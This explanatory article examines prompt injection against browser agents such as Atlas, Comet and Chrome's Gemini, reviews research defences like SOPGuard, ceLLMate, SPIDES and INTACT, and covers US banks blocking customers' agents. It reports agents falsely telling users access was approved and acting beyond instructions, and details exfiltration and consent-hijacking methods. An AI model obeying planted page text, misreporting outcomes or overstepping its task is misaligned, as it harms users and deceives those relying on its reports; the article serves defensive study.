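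In one example, the attacker planted an email telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email, treated it as a genuine instruction and sent the resignation letter instead.

Atlas was supposed to ask for confirmation before sending an email. OpenAI doesn't say whether Atlas asked in this case, or whether the test included a user who could refuse.

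OpenAI considers the reasoning records an advantage over criminals, who can't see them. But criminals can learn from what an agent tells its users, as Guardio did when it used Comet's explanations to improve a phishing page. OpenAI published no attack success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much the training helped. The company doubted that injection would ever be fully solved and advised Atlas users to limit logged-in access, give specific instructions and check confirmations carefully.

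Confirmation prompts protect the user only if the user is present, the prompt shows what the agent is about to do, and the user understands it. The agent must also be unable to approve the action itself.

### Users who aren't watching

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said of Atlas's agent at the launch, "You can watch it or you don't have to," according to Axios' *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas* (2025). The browser had "take control" and "stop" buttons, but these could prevent a mistake only if someone was there to press them, and Geoffrey Fowler had walked away from his computer when Operator bought the eggs.

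Watching also takes time. Futurism mentions an agent that took ten minutes to add three items to an Amazon cart and spent 16 minutes looking for flights. Most people could fill the cart faster themselves, so an agent they must watch constantly doesn't save them much time. In February 2026, OpenAI made the agent more persistent at tedious jobs such as going through hundreds of emails, according to the release notes in its *ChatGPT Atlas*. Users presumably want to delegate those jobs to avoid sitting through them.

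Watch mode could detect when a user had left, but presumably not whether a user who stayed was paying attention. Some attacks are also invisible even to a careful observer. *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks* (Nolan, 2025) describes a demonstration in which a button on a web page secretly replaced the user's clipboard with a malicious link. The user would have seen the agent click an ordinary button, and might have pasted the link into the browser much later.

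Confirming an action is less demanding than watching the agent because the user can do something else until the agent asks. But a user who has been away hasn't seen the earlier steps, so they have to rely on the information in the confirmation prompt.

### What a payment prompt shows

Suppose the user asks the agent to pay an $84 electricity bill. Following a planted instruction, the agent has filled in the bank's payment form with $840 and a criminal's account number instead of the supplier's. It is about to submit the form.

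| Prompt | Source of the details | What the user could notice |
|---|---|---|
| "Continue?" | None | Nothing about the payment |
| "Pay your electricity supplier $84?" | The agent's description | Only what the agent reports correctly |
| Payee, account number and $840 | The payment waiting at the bank | The wrong amount, and possibly the wrong payee |

The second prompt could hide the theft completely, even though it looks informative. The agent might repeat the user's original request instead of the details it has entered, or the planted text might control what it writes. Even with no attacker involved, Operator understated the cost of the eggs by $11.75.

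Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, found a similar problem in tests where agents tried to approve a third party's access to an account and the service refused. In two of 53 runs, the agent still told the user that access had been approved. Hossen also cites research on coding agents in which a person approved a summary that differed from what the software then ran.

The third prompt is much better because the bank takes the details from the payment it is about to make. The user should notice that $840 is too much, but may not recognise the account number. It would help if the bank showed the name registered to the account, or warned that the customer had never paid that account. If the bank instead shows a name that the criminal typed into the form, that name proves very little.

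OpenAI's cloud browser gives users some independent information when they sign in to a website. A second model checks the request for signs of phishing, and the user can see the site's address, preview the login form and inspect the live page. For payments, OpenAI says only that ChatGPT asks for confirmation in the chat. It doesn't say whether the payee and amount come from the website or from the model.

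### Users who approve anyway

People tend to read prompts less carefully after seeing many harmless ones, an effect security researchers call warning fatigue. An agent that is usually right produces mostly harmless prompts. If it gets 99% of payments right, the user would be asked to approve roughly a hundred correct payments for each wrong one, and at 99.9% about a thousand.

Confirmations can still prevent losses in these circumstances. A user who catches half the wrong payments halves the number that go through. But OpenAI's 100% figure for financial transactions measures how often the agent asked for confirmation, not how often a user would have spotted a mistake. Prompts for each new website may also make users check payment confirmations less carefully, because they get used to clicking "allow".

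People also approve harmful requests that they have read. In consent phishing, a criminal registers an app with a service such as an email provider and persuades people to give it access to their accounts. The provider's genuine consent screen may describe the request accurately, but the victim approves it because they believe the criminal's explanation of why the access is needed.

An agent can pass on that explanation in its own words. Hossen found that in 49 of the 53 runs where the service refused the access, the agent told the user in its final answer to approve the access as a next step. A user might ignore this advice on a stranger's web page but follow it when it comes from their own assistant.

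### Agents that press the button themselves

A click on a website's confirmation button used to be reasonable evidence that a person had agreed to something, but now a browser agent may be the one clicking. Hossen tested how easily text on a web page could make an agent do this. The experiment ran on a private server in June 2026 and used the open-source framework Browser Use with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5.

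In the main scenario, the user asked the agent to read a page about a billing export and summarise the next steps. A two-sentence note on the page presented an access review as a required first step. The agent followed a link to a different origin, where a third party was requesting access to the user's account, and pressed "Approve access". The user had not mentioned granting access.

In the other scenario, the user asked the agent to complete any setup tasks listed in a guide. The guide supplied a web address to receive the account's billing data, and the agent registered it. The user had asked for the setup work, but the attacker had chosen where the data would go. An instruction to "pay the bill on this page" is risky in the same way because the page supplies the account number.

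The agents completed the unauthorised action in all 73 attack runs, 53 in the first scenario and 20 in the second. When a harmless note replaced the malicious one, they didn't attempt it in any of 92 runs. A version of the consent screen that asked the reader to review the details before approving made no difference.

Hossen then told Claude Haiku 4.5 that only the user's request could authorise an approval and that it shouldn't trust text on web pages. It still approved the access in seven of ten runs. On another version of the pages, which labelled the malicious note as untrusted, the same instruction reduced approvals to one in ten, but a real attacker won't add that label.

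These results don't mean that every browser agent will approve every request. Each combination of model, page and defence had only five to ten completed runs, and the main tests used one malicious note per scenario. Seven approvals in ten runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 35% to 93%. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, approved the access in four of ten runs on the labelled pages without the extra instruction, and in none of ten when the note was less direct and in small print.

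The experiment also lacked commercial safeguards. OpenAI's desktop app is supposed to ask for confirmation before changing account permissions, which could have interrupted both attacks. That confirmation appears in ChatGPT, outside the web page, so a page can't present it as another button for the agent to click. Hossen's test service also required no password or second check for approval, while many banks require one for a new payee.

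### Checking the request at the service

Hossen's most successful defence put the check in the service that received the request. Before the agent started, the service got a list of what the user's task authorised, such as giving a named app access to a named account. It rejected anything else. If the user had asked only for a summary, the list was empty.

The agents still sent the unauthorised request in all 70 attack runs, sometimes more than once, making 103 attempts in total. The service rejected every attempt, but allowed the action in all 73 runs where the user had explicitly requested it.

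The list had to name the account as well as the app. In one test, the user authorised access to one account, but the page requested access to another with a similar name. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to approve the wrong account in all five runs, and the service stopped it each time. GPT-5.5 detected the mismatch and didn't try to approve the wrong account in any of its eight runs. If the list had named only the app, the service would have accepted Haiku's requests.

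A bank could apply the same check to payments. The user would give the bank the payee's account number and the amount before the agent opened any other page, and the bank would refuse any payment that didn't match. If a planted instruction then led the agent to submit an $840 payment to a criminal's account, the bank wouldn't send the money.

To do this, the bank would need to recognise when an agent was using the account and receive the user's authorisation through a channel that neither the agent nor a web page could change. Hossen's server had both from the start, and its program for working out what the user had authorised could process only two fixed forms of request. Software that interpreted ordinary sentences would sometimes misinterpret them. The check would also have to cover every way of making a payment, or an attacker could send the agent to an unchecked one.

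Under Hossen's rule, "pay my electricity bill" would not authorise a payment, because it doesn't specify an account or an amount. The user would have to look up the bill and enter both, which is much of the work they wanted the agent to do. For a regular supplier, the bank could use a saved payee and a maximum amount, so the user would only have to do this once.

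## Gemini in Chrome and research prototypes: limits the model cannot override

Hossen's check runs at the service that receives the agent's request. A browser can also apply limits before the request leaves the user's computer. Google published a design for this on 8 December 2025, ahead of the launch of auto browse. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a mix of fixed rules and additional models. Only the fixed rules are enforced limits, meaning that they hold regardless of a model's output.

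### How Chrome checks its agent

According to Parker, a Gemini model called the planner reads pages and proposes actions. Google trains it on known attacks and tells it to put the user's instructions ahead of anything on the page. Parker still considers the planner vulnerable to prompt injection, so the design puts other controls around it.

A second Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each action against the user's request, as Anthropic's action classifier does. The critic receives a description of the action but not the raw page, so hidden text on the page can't reach it directly. If the critic rejects an action, the planner tries another plan, and after repeated failures it can hand the task back to the user.

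Chrome also limits which websites the agent can use. For each task, a "gating function" sorts the relevant origins into a read-only set, whose pages the agent can read, and a read-writable set, where it can also click and type. Chrome hides from the model any frame (an embedded page from another site) whose origin is in neither set. A version of the critic vets each move to a new origin, including redirects. In the 2025 audit of Comet, this would have added a check between the fake CAPTCHA page and the Gmail inbox. However, Google's first version tracked only the read-writable set.

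| Control | What decides | Enforced limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Reject actions that don't fit the task | The critic, a model | No |
| Keep the agent to relevant origins | A model judges relevance, and the browser applies the result | Partly |
| Restrict web addresses written by the planner to known, public ones | Fixed code | Yes |
| Ask before opening a banking or medical site | A fixed list | Yes, for sites on the list |
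| Ask before signing in with a saved password | The browser, which doesn't give the model the password | Probably |
| Ask before a payment, purchase or message | Partly a classifier | Not reliably |
| Detect injections on each page | A classifier | No |

For a bank customer, the fixed list is the strongest of these controls because an injection on another site can't take the agent to a listed bank without the user's approval. But a user who wants a bill paid will approve the visit, and the next check depends on a model detecting that a payment is about to happen. Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause" before a payment.

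The post gives no attack success rates, so it doesn't show how well the layers work together. It also describes a first version that Google planned to adjust, so the current controls may differ.

### Why separation between sites fails

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, published in January 2026, describes attacks on several agentic browsers. The firm doesn't name the browsers because their developers declined coordinated disclosure. It divides the system into four "trust zones": the agent's conversation, the servers that run the model, each website the user visits, and the wider internet. Browsers normally keep websites apart, but an agent's tools carry data between all four zones.

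In one attack, a malicious page contained instructions for the agent to fetch personal data from a site where the user was logged in. The browser automatically attached the user's cookies, so the site returned the data, and the agent sent it out in a web address. Trail of Bits compares this to cross-site request forgery, an older attack in which a hostile page makes the browser send a request that another site accepts as the user's. Websites commonly defend against forgery by requiring a secret value that only their own pages contain, but this doesn't help here because the agent opens the real page and uses it as the user would.

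In another attack, the agent opened a login link on a malicious page and silently signed the user in to the attacker's account. The user might then enter private information there, believing the account was their own.

Limiting the agent to approved domains didn't always prevent leaks. The testers had the agent look up a nonexistent address under an approved domain, with the stolen data in the address. Anyone able to watch unencrypted address lookups could read the data. The testers also hid data in Google searches alongside very unusual words, then recovered it through the tool that shows website owners which searches bring up their pages.

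The firm suggests extending the same-origin policy to agents by keeping a list of every origin whose content has entered the conversation. With no origins on the list, the agent can send requests anywhere. With one, it can send requests only to that origin. With two or more, it can't send any, because the software can't tell which origin influenced the model. This would stop many leaks, but an agent that had read an electricity bill and then opened the bank's site could not submit the payment.

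It also wouldn't stop attacks within a single site. In one test, a malicious Instagram message made the agent collect the user's contact names or message snippets, which the agent could send out through Instagram's own chat.

### A same-origin policy that asks the user

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) measured how often agents carry private data between sites. In the main test, the agent first used a page containing private information, then visited a page with an injected request for it. On imitation banking pages, ChatGPT Atlas with GPT-5.5 leaked the requested data in 9 of 15 runs, and Comet with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 10 of 15.

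Even without an attacker, the agent copied private data out of a frame from another site every time the user asked it to post a summary of everything visible on the page. Without an injection, it didn't copy private data between the two sites when it visited them one after the other.

The researchers' defence, SOPGuard, allows data to cross between sites if the user agrees:

1. When the agent reads a page, the software labels the text with that page's origin.
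2. When the agent produces something new, such as a summary or a total, the model identifies which earlier items it used. The new text inherits their labels.
3. Before the agent types anything into a page, ordinary code compares the text's labels with the page's origin.
4. If they differ, the browser pauses and asks the user to approve or deny the transfer.

The second step depends on the model, so SOPGuard is only partly an enforced limit. The software could avoid relying on the model by giving each new item the labels of every site the agent had visited, but then it would warn users about many harmless actions. GPT-5.4 and the older o3 assigned labels that had an average overlap of at least 95.5% with those of human annotators.

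SOPGuard eliminated unauthorised transfers in the main tests, although a user could still approve one by mistake. An adaptive attack that also tried to corrupt the labels succeeded slightly more often. On four sets of ordinary tasks, it had no measurable effect on completion but made the agent 2% to 6% slower.

### ceLLMate: checking web requests

Useful rules about an agent's clicks are hard to write, because the same click can open an email or delete one depending on what is under the pointer. In *CELLMATE*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) blocked an agent from navigating directly to the website Hacker News, but the agent searched for it on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

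The ceLLMate system checks the web request that a click produces. Each site publishes an "agent sitemap" that matches its requests to named actions, such as placing an order. The site's developers, or another trusted party, then write permissions for those actions. On Amazon, a permission might allow one order of up to $50. Without the one-order limit, an agent could get around the cap by placing two orders of $49.

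Before the agent starts, a model reads the user's request and selects the smallest suitable set of permissions. It sees no web pages at this stage, so an injection can't influence the choice. The user reviews the selection, and a browser extension then enforces it by blocking requests outside it. The usefulness of this limit depends on whether the model and the user chose the right permissions.

For the security test, Meng and colleagues wrote 12 scripts that attacked GitLab, a site where programmers store code. The scripts imitated an agent entirely under an attacker's control and tried actions such as deleting projects and stealing access tokens. The user's task required only reading and writing "issues", which are posts about problems in the code. ceLLMate blocked all 12 attacks, each of which attempted something the permissions didn't cover. The researchers acknowledge that their system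 can't stop an agent from misusing an action it is allowed to take, such as posting a harmful comment.

The evaluation didn't measure how many whole tasks an agent could still finish. In a separate test, the models chose the right permissions for at least 94% of tasks. On the 32 shopping tasks that also required details such as a spending limit, they got everything right 81% to 97% of the time. The system grants no permissions for instructions that don't name a website, such as "Purchase a coffee maker" and presumably "pay my electricity bill". Checking requests made page loading 7% to 15% slower.

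### SPIDES: tracking where information came from

A payment can be allowed and still be wrong, so it helps to know what led the agent to make it. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) tracks this with labels that websites attach to parts of their pages. One label shows whether the site's operator vouches for the content, and another lists who may receive it. A shop could vouch for its prices but not for customer reviews, and restrict a saved card number to the user and the shop.

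SPIDES replaces untrusted and private content with placeholders before the agent sees the page. The agent can pass some content to an isolated model, which has no tools, or ask to see it. If it asks to see a review, the software records that untrusted text may have influenced everything the agent does afterwards. Two rules then apply:

- On a site where the user may have an account, the agent can click or submit a form only if no untrusted content has influenced the action.
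- Private data can go to another site only if its label permits that site, or if no untrusted content has influenced the decision to send it.

SPIDES prompts the user to approve anything that breaks these rules. Ordinary software applies the rules, so the protection doesn't depend on the model detecting an attack.

The researchers tested SPIDES on 28 imitation websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. Fifty of the attacks used planted instructions. To test the worst case, the researchers had the agent attempt whatever the attacker wanted once these instructions reached it. The other six attacks planted false data that the agent needed for its task. No attack succeeded against SPIDES with any of five models. Between 53% and 73% succeeded against SOPGuard, which doesn't check attacks within one site or harmful actions that carry no data between sites. On the six false-data attacks, SOPGuard's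 failure rate was 30% to 50%.

SPIDES reduced the completion rate for ordinary tasks from about 91% to 86% with GPT-5.6 Sol, and from about 88% to 77% with the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra. With Claude Opus 5.5, the rate rose from about 58% to 67%. Safety filters had been blocking some tasks involving credentials or phishing messages, and hiding private material from the main model avoided some of those refusals.

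The defence also needed an average of 1.84 user approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard, and roughly doubled the estimated cost of running the model. Zverev and colleagues assumed a user who judged every approval request correctly. Real users approve some requests without checking them, so the attack success rate of zero is a best case.

### INTACT: limiting what each part of a page can do

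*What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026), also published in October, describes an approach that doesn't rely on websites to label anything. A browser already distinguishes links, which can open a page, from plain paragraphs, which can't. An agent loses this distinction when it reads the whole page as text, because a paragraph can lead it to click a link elsewhere.

Iqbal's system, INTACT, shows the model one element of the page at a time, such as a button, a text box or a paragraph. For each element, the model decides whether the task requires it to click, type or select something there. INTACT also shows it the actions it has already chosen, but not the text of other elements. Ordinary code then rejects any action that the element doesn't support, and prompts the user before acting on content from a third party, such as an advertiser.

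INTACT identifies third-party content by recording which script created or changed each element. On 1,270 real web pages, the browser's own records attributed 58.7% of third-party elements to the site itself. This is a weakness in Chrome's approach of hiding frames from unrelated origins, because an outside company's script can write text directly into the main page, where it appears to come from the site.

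Iqbal planted attacks on 1,091 of these pages and told the model to obey any instructions it found. A conventional agent, which read the whole page at once, planned to follow 73.1% of the attacks. With INTACT, 12.8% got through the planning stage, and those could at most produce a request for the user's consent. Most of these requests were for the attacker's own buttons or text boxes.

In one example, a checkout page had an embedded payment form. The payment company had added a hidden text box for the names of the items in the cart, which it had no right to see. The conventional agent filled in the box, but INTACT left it empty because the model never saw the cart and the hidden box together. INTACT still required consent before entering the card details, since the whole form belonged to a third party.

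Isolation makes some ordinary tasks harder. INTACT can't compare prices in different parts of a page, for example. Iqbal estimates that isolation disrupts 3.7% of tasks. Another model rated 10% of INTACT's plans as inappropriate, compared with 4.9% of the conventional agent's, but its ratings were inconclusive for about a third of each system's plans. INTACT took 83 seconds to plan a task instead of 2.5, though running the model calls in parallel could shorten that considerably. The study covered only attacks on a single page, while paying a bill may involve several pages.

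### Paying a bill under each design

Suppose a user asks the agent to pay an $84 electricity bill and lets it use the supplier's and the bank's websites. A criminal has posted a comment on the supplier's help page. In one version, the criminal instructs the agent to send the user's bank balance to a third site. In the other, the criminal claims that the supplier has a new account number and gives the number of their own account. The table shows how each design's published rules would apply to this example, which none of the researchers tested.

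| Design | Balance sent to a third site | False account number | Genuine payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome, December 2025 | The origin limits and critic should stop it | May pass unless the user notices it | Needs the user's approval |
| Trail of Bits' proposed rule | Blocked | Blocked | Also blocked |
| SOPGuard | Warns the user | Warns the user | Gives the same warning |
| ceLLMate | Blocked | Passes unless the permission names the payee | Works within the permissions |
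| SPIDES | Needs approval if the agent has read the comment | Needs approval if the supplier labelled the comment | Can proceed without approval |
| INTACT | The comment can't trigger it | The comment can't change the payee | User must supply the account number |

The third site has no part in paying the bill, so a browser can block it without interpreting the comment. But Wang and colleagues describe SOPGuard as checking text the agent types into a page, so it might miss a balance hidden in a web address.

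The false account number is harder to block because the agent is using two permitted sites to do what the user asked. Chrome's critic would receive a proposal for an electricity payment, which fits the request, but not the page that supplied the number. SOPGuard would detect the number moving from the supplier's site to the bank's, but the real number has to move between the same sites, so the user would get a warning about those two sites in both cases.

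SPIDES can distinguish the two numbers by their source. If the supplier labels the bill as trusted and the comment as untrusted, the agent can use the number on the bill without approval. To use the number in the comment, the agent has to read untrusted text, so the payment needs approval. However, SPIDES treats unlabelled content on a trusted site as trusted, so if the supplier forgets to label its comments, the agent could use the false number without approval.

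Approving the payee beforehand, as in Hossen's check, doesn't depend on those labels. With ceLLMate, the bank could offer a permission for one payment of up to $84 to a named account. This would protect the user even if the criminal had altered the bill itself, provided the user got the correct account number from somewhere else. Without the payee condition, the $84 cap would limit the loss but wouldn't prevent it.

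INTACT is more restrictive. As Iqbal describes it, the model can't copy text from one part of a page to another, so it could copy neither the false account number nor the genuine one from the bill. The user would have to include the account number and amount in the request.

### What websites would have to provide

Of these systems, only Chrome's is part of a widely used product. The other four are research prototypes, and their teams have all released the code. SOPGuard runs in a modified version of BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, and ceLLMate is a Chrome extension. SPIDES uses a modified version of Playwright, a tool for automating browsers, while INTACT controls an ordinary copy of Chromium, the open-source browser that Chrome is based on.

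SOPGuard and INTACT need nothing from websites. ceLLMate needs a sitemap for each site, and someone has to update it when the site changes. The researchers wrote one by hand for GitLab, covering 51 types of request. SPIDES needs labels on any content that is private or that the operator can't vouch for, including on pages that change constantly.

Researchers disagree about whether websites would write agent sitemaps. Meng and colleagues point out that developers already write Content Security Policies, which tell browsers what content a page may load, and argue that developers have similar reasons to write agent sitemaps. Iqbal argues the opposite, because websites have adopted these policies slowly and incompletely.

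A bank has more reason than most sites to make the effort, and it could start with the few requests that move money. ceLLMate's payee condition would need only the bank's cooperation to guard against the false account number, while SPIDES would also need the electricity supplier to label its pages.

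## US banks block customers' agents and offer narrower access

A bank could enforce a named payee or a spending limit only if it first gave agents access on agreed terms. In October 2026 several of the largest US financial firms said they were blocking customers' agents, at least those that logged in with the customer's own password. The agent most often in the news was Muse, a personal assistant that Meta had launched in early September. According to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*, it can browse, fill out forms, negotiate and make purchases. Although Muse isn't a browser that the user operates, it can do much the same things in a bank account as an agentic browser if it has the user's password, and the bank has similar trouble recognising it.

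### What the banks said publicly

On JPMorgan Chase's third-quarter earnings call on 13 October, an analyst asked about the risk agents pose to banks. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, replied, "You don't want rogue agents, and there could be thousands of them." He also said that JPMorgan uses agents internally and is "not against agents or for agents", according to ABC Money's *Dimon says JPMorgan will not let outside AI agents into customer accounts* (2026). He ruled out "just any" outside agent, so the bank may still allow ones it has vetted.

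A spokeswoman told CNBC the same day that JPMorgan already blocked outside agents from acting for retail customers. She said the bank doesn't let third parties obtain customers' credentials and log in for them "because it is not safe".

Other firms described similar policies within days. *Charles Schwab, JPMorgan Restrict Third-Party AI Agents Over Security Risk* (Pan, 2026) reports that Rick Wurster, chief executive of the brokerage Charles Schwab, told analysts on 14 October that the firm was blocking unauthorised agents that tried to log in for clients. He later named Muse as one of these agents. Also on 14 October, Brian Moynihan, chief executive of Bank of America, told CNBC that his bank was working with AI providers to ensure that a person authorises any money leaving an account. Citigroup said it doesn't allow third-party agents to log in to accounts or make transactions on its digital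 banking platforms.

### What unnamed sources added

On 22 October, Axios, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that banks had found AI agents inside customers' accounts, and that some had contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of the customer. Mint's *US banks allegedly detect unauthorised AI agents accessing customer accounts* describes the report in detail. Reuters then confirmed part of it. Two people told the news agency that major banks were blocking agents from operating inside accounts and making transactions (Nair, Basil and colleagues, *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts*). Only Axios reported that agents had gone beyond their instructions.

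Neither report establishes that any customer lost money. Axios did not say how many accounts were affected, as International Business Times' *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* points out. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson told Axios that the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms".

It's also unclear what the agents had done without permission. A bank can see what happens in an account but not what the customer asked the agent to do, so it would usually need the customer to report that an agent had exceeded its instructions. An unexpected action could be overreach, a prompt injection or a standing task the customer had forgotten. In CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026), Axios reporter Madison Mills said that in many cases customers had simply given their login details to an agent the bank hadn't vetted.

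| Institution | Public position | Added by unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Outside agents may not log in with customers' credentials | Nothing specific |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised agents, including Muse | Nothing specific |
| Citigroup | Outside agents may not log in or make transactions | Nothing specific |
| Bank of America | Wants a person to authorise money leaving an account | Restricts agents' access |
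| Morgan Stanley | Has seen no rogue agents on its platforms | Blocks outside agents |
| Wells Fargo | Permits agents at the customer's own risk | Is responding to the risks from agents |

Wells Fargo is the exception. Its new terms, effective from 24 November, do not ban agents outright, although the bank can limit or end an agent's access at any time, according to the National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026).

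Since then, banks have mostly changed their warnings and contracts. In late October, Bank of America asked customers not to share their usernames and passwords with AI tools, according to TechRadar's *Bank of America tells customers to stop sharing banking passwords*. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that Citigroup, PNC and Citizens changed their terms in November to make customers responsible for what their agents do. It also reports that Google and Anthropic have introduced read-only tools for analysing a user's finances.

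### Four users with the same password

The National Law Review says that a bank's systems can't tell an agent with the customer's password from the customer. The agent has the same permissions, no limits of its own and no separate audit trail. But banks can evidently recognise some agents, because Schwab counts the ones it blocks. A person in the industry told Reuters that banks typically flag and block transactions when a customer has shared a login.

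None of these statements explains how the banks block agents. Fraud-detection systems generally compare a login with the customer's usual device, network address and habits. They can also look for traces of automation software and typing or clicking too fast or too regular for a person. These signals depend heavily on where the agent runs.

| Who is acting | Password or session | Device and network | What the bank can't see |
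|---|---|---|---|
| The customer | Valid | Usually familiar | Whether someone is deceiving the customer |
| A permitted agent in the customer's browser | Valid | Familiar | The customer's request |
| A permitted agent in a remote browser | Valid | Probably a data centre | The customer's request |
| A hijacked agent | Valid | The same as before the hijack | The page or email that hijacked it |
| A thief with a stolen password | Valid | Unfamiliar, unless disguised | How the thief got the password |

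A permitted agent in a remote browser can look much like a thief to the bank, since both use the right password from an unfamiliar computer. An agent in the customer's own browser is harder to detect because it shares the customer's device, network address and cookies. The bank may notice only unusual clicking, or may not detect the agent at all.

Hijacked agents are the hardest to identify because the software and the session are the same before and after the hijack, and the instruction that changed the agent's behaviour may be in an email the bank never sees. The bank can still examine the transaction. A large payment to a new payee is suspicious whoever makes it, though genuine customers sometimes make them too.

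A detector that looks accurate can still block many customers who log in themselves. Suppose one login in 1,000 comes from an agent, and the detector catches 95% of agents while wrongly flagging 0.5% of people. Out of a million logins, it would flag 950 agents and 4,995 people, so about 84% of flagged logins would come from people. The bank could ask for further proof instead of blocking these logins, but an agent that can read the customer's login codes may pass that check too.

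Digital Trends' *US banks want to block AI agents from moving your money* reports that, according to Wurster, Schwab blocks major agents ten to twenty times a week. He takes this as a sign that few people trust AI with their accounts. The number is tiny for a firm with $13.3 trillion in client assets, but it is hard to interpret because it includes only the agents that Schwab recognised and may miss those in customers' own browsers.

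Agents could identify themselves instead. Meta says it is developing a protocol called Poppy to tell companies when a personal agent is acting for a customer. To stop other software from impersonating an agent, its provider could sign each request cryptographically, much as websites prove their identity to browsers. This would help a bank recognise a permitted agent and apply special limits to it. But a hijacked agent would still identify itself correctly, and a thief would have no reason to use the protocol.

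### Security and deposits

The banks have good security reasons for the blocks. Published tests have found that agents can follow planted instructions, fall for scams and make mistakes even when no one is attacking them. An agent with a customer's password can do everything the customer can do online, though its task may only require checking a balance. There is "no undo button on a wire transfer", Danny Lohrfink, a co-founder of the financial planning company Wealth.com, said in The Daily Upside's *Why Some Banks Are Blocking AI Access*.

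The blocks also protect the banks' income. US checking accounts pay about 0.1% interest on average, while some online accounts pay 3.3% to 5%. A household with $5,000 in checking would earn about $5 a year, compared with $200 at 4%. An agent could check rates every day and move money the household didn't need for bills to a higher-paying account.

Torsten Sløk, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, has called the possible result an "agentic bank run", driven by software seeking better returns rather than by customers who fear the bank will fail. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on them would cost the banks $47 billion a year, nearly half of their combined earnings, according to The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026).

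That figure assumes the banks would have to pay the higher rate on all $1.6 trillion, although people and businesses need to keep some of that money available. Charlie Scharf, chief executive of Wells Fargo, calls the predicted exodus "completely overdone", because customers can already move their savings online quickly. He has an interest in reassuring investors, but he is right that many people leave money in low-paying accounts despite having easy alternatives. An agent could change that by moving the money for them.

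Schwab faces a similar risk. It earns substantial profits from the cash in clients' brokerage accounts, on which it pays almost no interest. Mint's *AI could kill the brokerage industry’s cash cow* reported in May 2026 that investors were worried about AI tools moving that cash elsewhere.

The firms are also building assistants that would compete with outside agents. JPMorgan is testing Smart Cash, which forecasts a customer's cash flow and moves funds to increase the return, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026). Schwab began rolling out an assistant called Charley in October. Charles Schwab's *Meet Charley, Schwab's New AI-Powered Assistant* (2026) says it can answer questions, add beneficiaries and update a client's contact details.

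The two motives are hard to separate because both lead a bank to stop outside agents from moving money. JPMorgan's objection to password sharing predates Muse. Its finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, said on the October call that the bank had long opposed screen scraping, in which a company logs in as the customer and copies data from the web pages. But JPMorgan's stance on data access has also had a commercial side. Its dispute with Plaid, a company that connects apps to bank accounts, ended with Plaid agreeing to pay for access, according to PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents*.

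A bank could test how much of its objection is about security by allowing narrower transfers. For example, it could let an agent move up to $500 a month to a savings account that the customer had registered and confirmed elsewhere. A hijacked agent couldn't send this money to a criminal unless the criminal had also changed the registered account. If the bank still refused after the technical work was done, its wish to keep deposits would be a more convincing explanation. For now, security is enough to justify blocking agents that use full passwords, whatever the bank's other reasons.

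### The case for letting customers choose

David Sacks, a technology investor, argues that most of the activity Axios reported was customers sharing logins so that agents could act for them, and that it was "in no way" cyberattacks. He wants banks to support agents that customers direct. Blaze Media's *Banks warn customers* (2026) quotes his example of American Express, an authorised connection in Muse that lets users grant, limit and revoke access. Sacks agrees that read-only access is a sensible first step and that full access with a password needs more caution.

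Customers may also have good reasons to prefer an outside agent. A bank has little reason to let its assistant recommend a competitor's savings account, while an independent agent could compare all the accounts on offer. It could also work across several banks, or help someone who finds a bank's website difficult to use. However, an outside agent may also serve commercial interests, especially if its developer earns money from recommendations.

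American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?* reported in June 2026 that the financial companies Robinhood and Coinbase were letting customers use their own agents to trade and manage money. Daniela Hawkins, a partner at the consulting firm Capco, told American Banker that banks that don't adapt could become "a ledger in the background".

Businesses have long used mandates to give other people limited access to their bank accounts. A corporate mandate can set spending limits, require two approvals and record who authorised each payment. Theo Wasserberg, an executive at the financial software company Embat, suggests using the same arrangement for agents, whose digital mandates could list what they may see and do. This would address much of the security objection without forcing customers to use the bank's own assistant, but the bank would have to build and maintain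 the system.

### Reading an account without the password

The banks already permit some read-only access through data providers such as Plaid. In the safer version, the customer never gives the password to the agent or to the provider:

1. The agent's app sends the customer to the bank's own login page.
2. The customer logs in and chooses which accounts to share.
3. The bank gives the data provider a token, a long string that stands for this permission.
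4. When the agent needs a balance, the provider sends the token to the bank and passes the answer back.

This token can't authorise payments, and the customer can cancel it without changing the password. But some connections still use the customer's login. Mother Jones reports that Muse connects through services like Plaid, and that users either give Plaid their bank credentials or authorise it through the bank's portal. If they give Plaid their credentials, the agent may only be able to read the account, but Plaid holds a password that allows much more.

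Schwab plans a direct connection using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI applications to outside data and tools. With MCP, a company runs a server that offers a set of named operations. Schwab's server could offer operations for looking up a balance or retrieving investment research, but none for moving money. International Business Times notes that this limit would come from the permissions Schwab sets, because MCP can handle payments as easily as balance lookups.

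Both routes also help the bank recognize agents. It knows that a request came through the connection and which permission it used, so it doesn't have to guess from mouse movements. A hijacked agent could still read everything the customer had shared and send it to someone else through another tool. Transactions reveal details such as a customer's employer, their doctor and the dates they are away from home.

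### An attack in a payment reference

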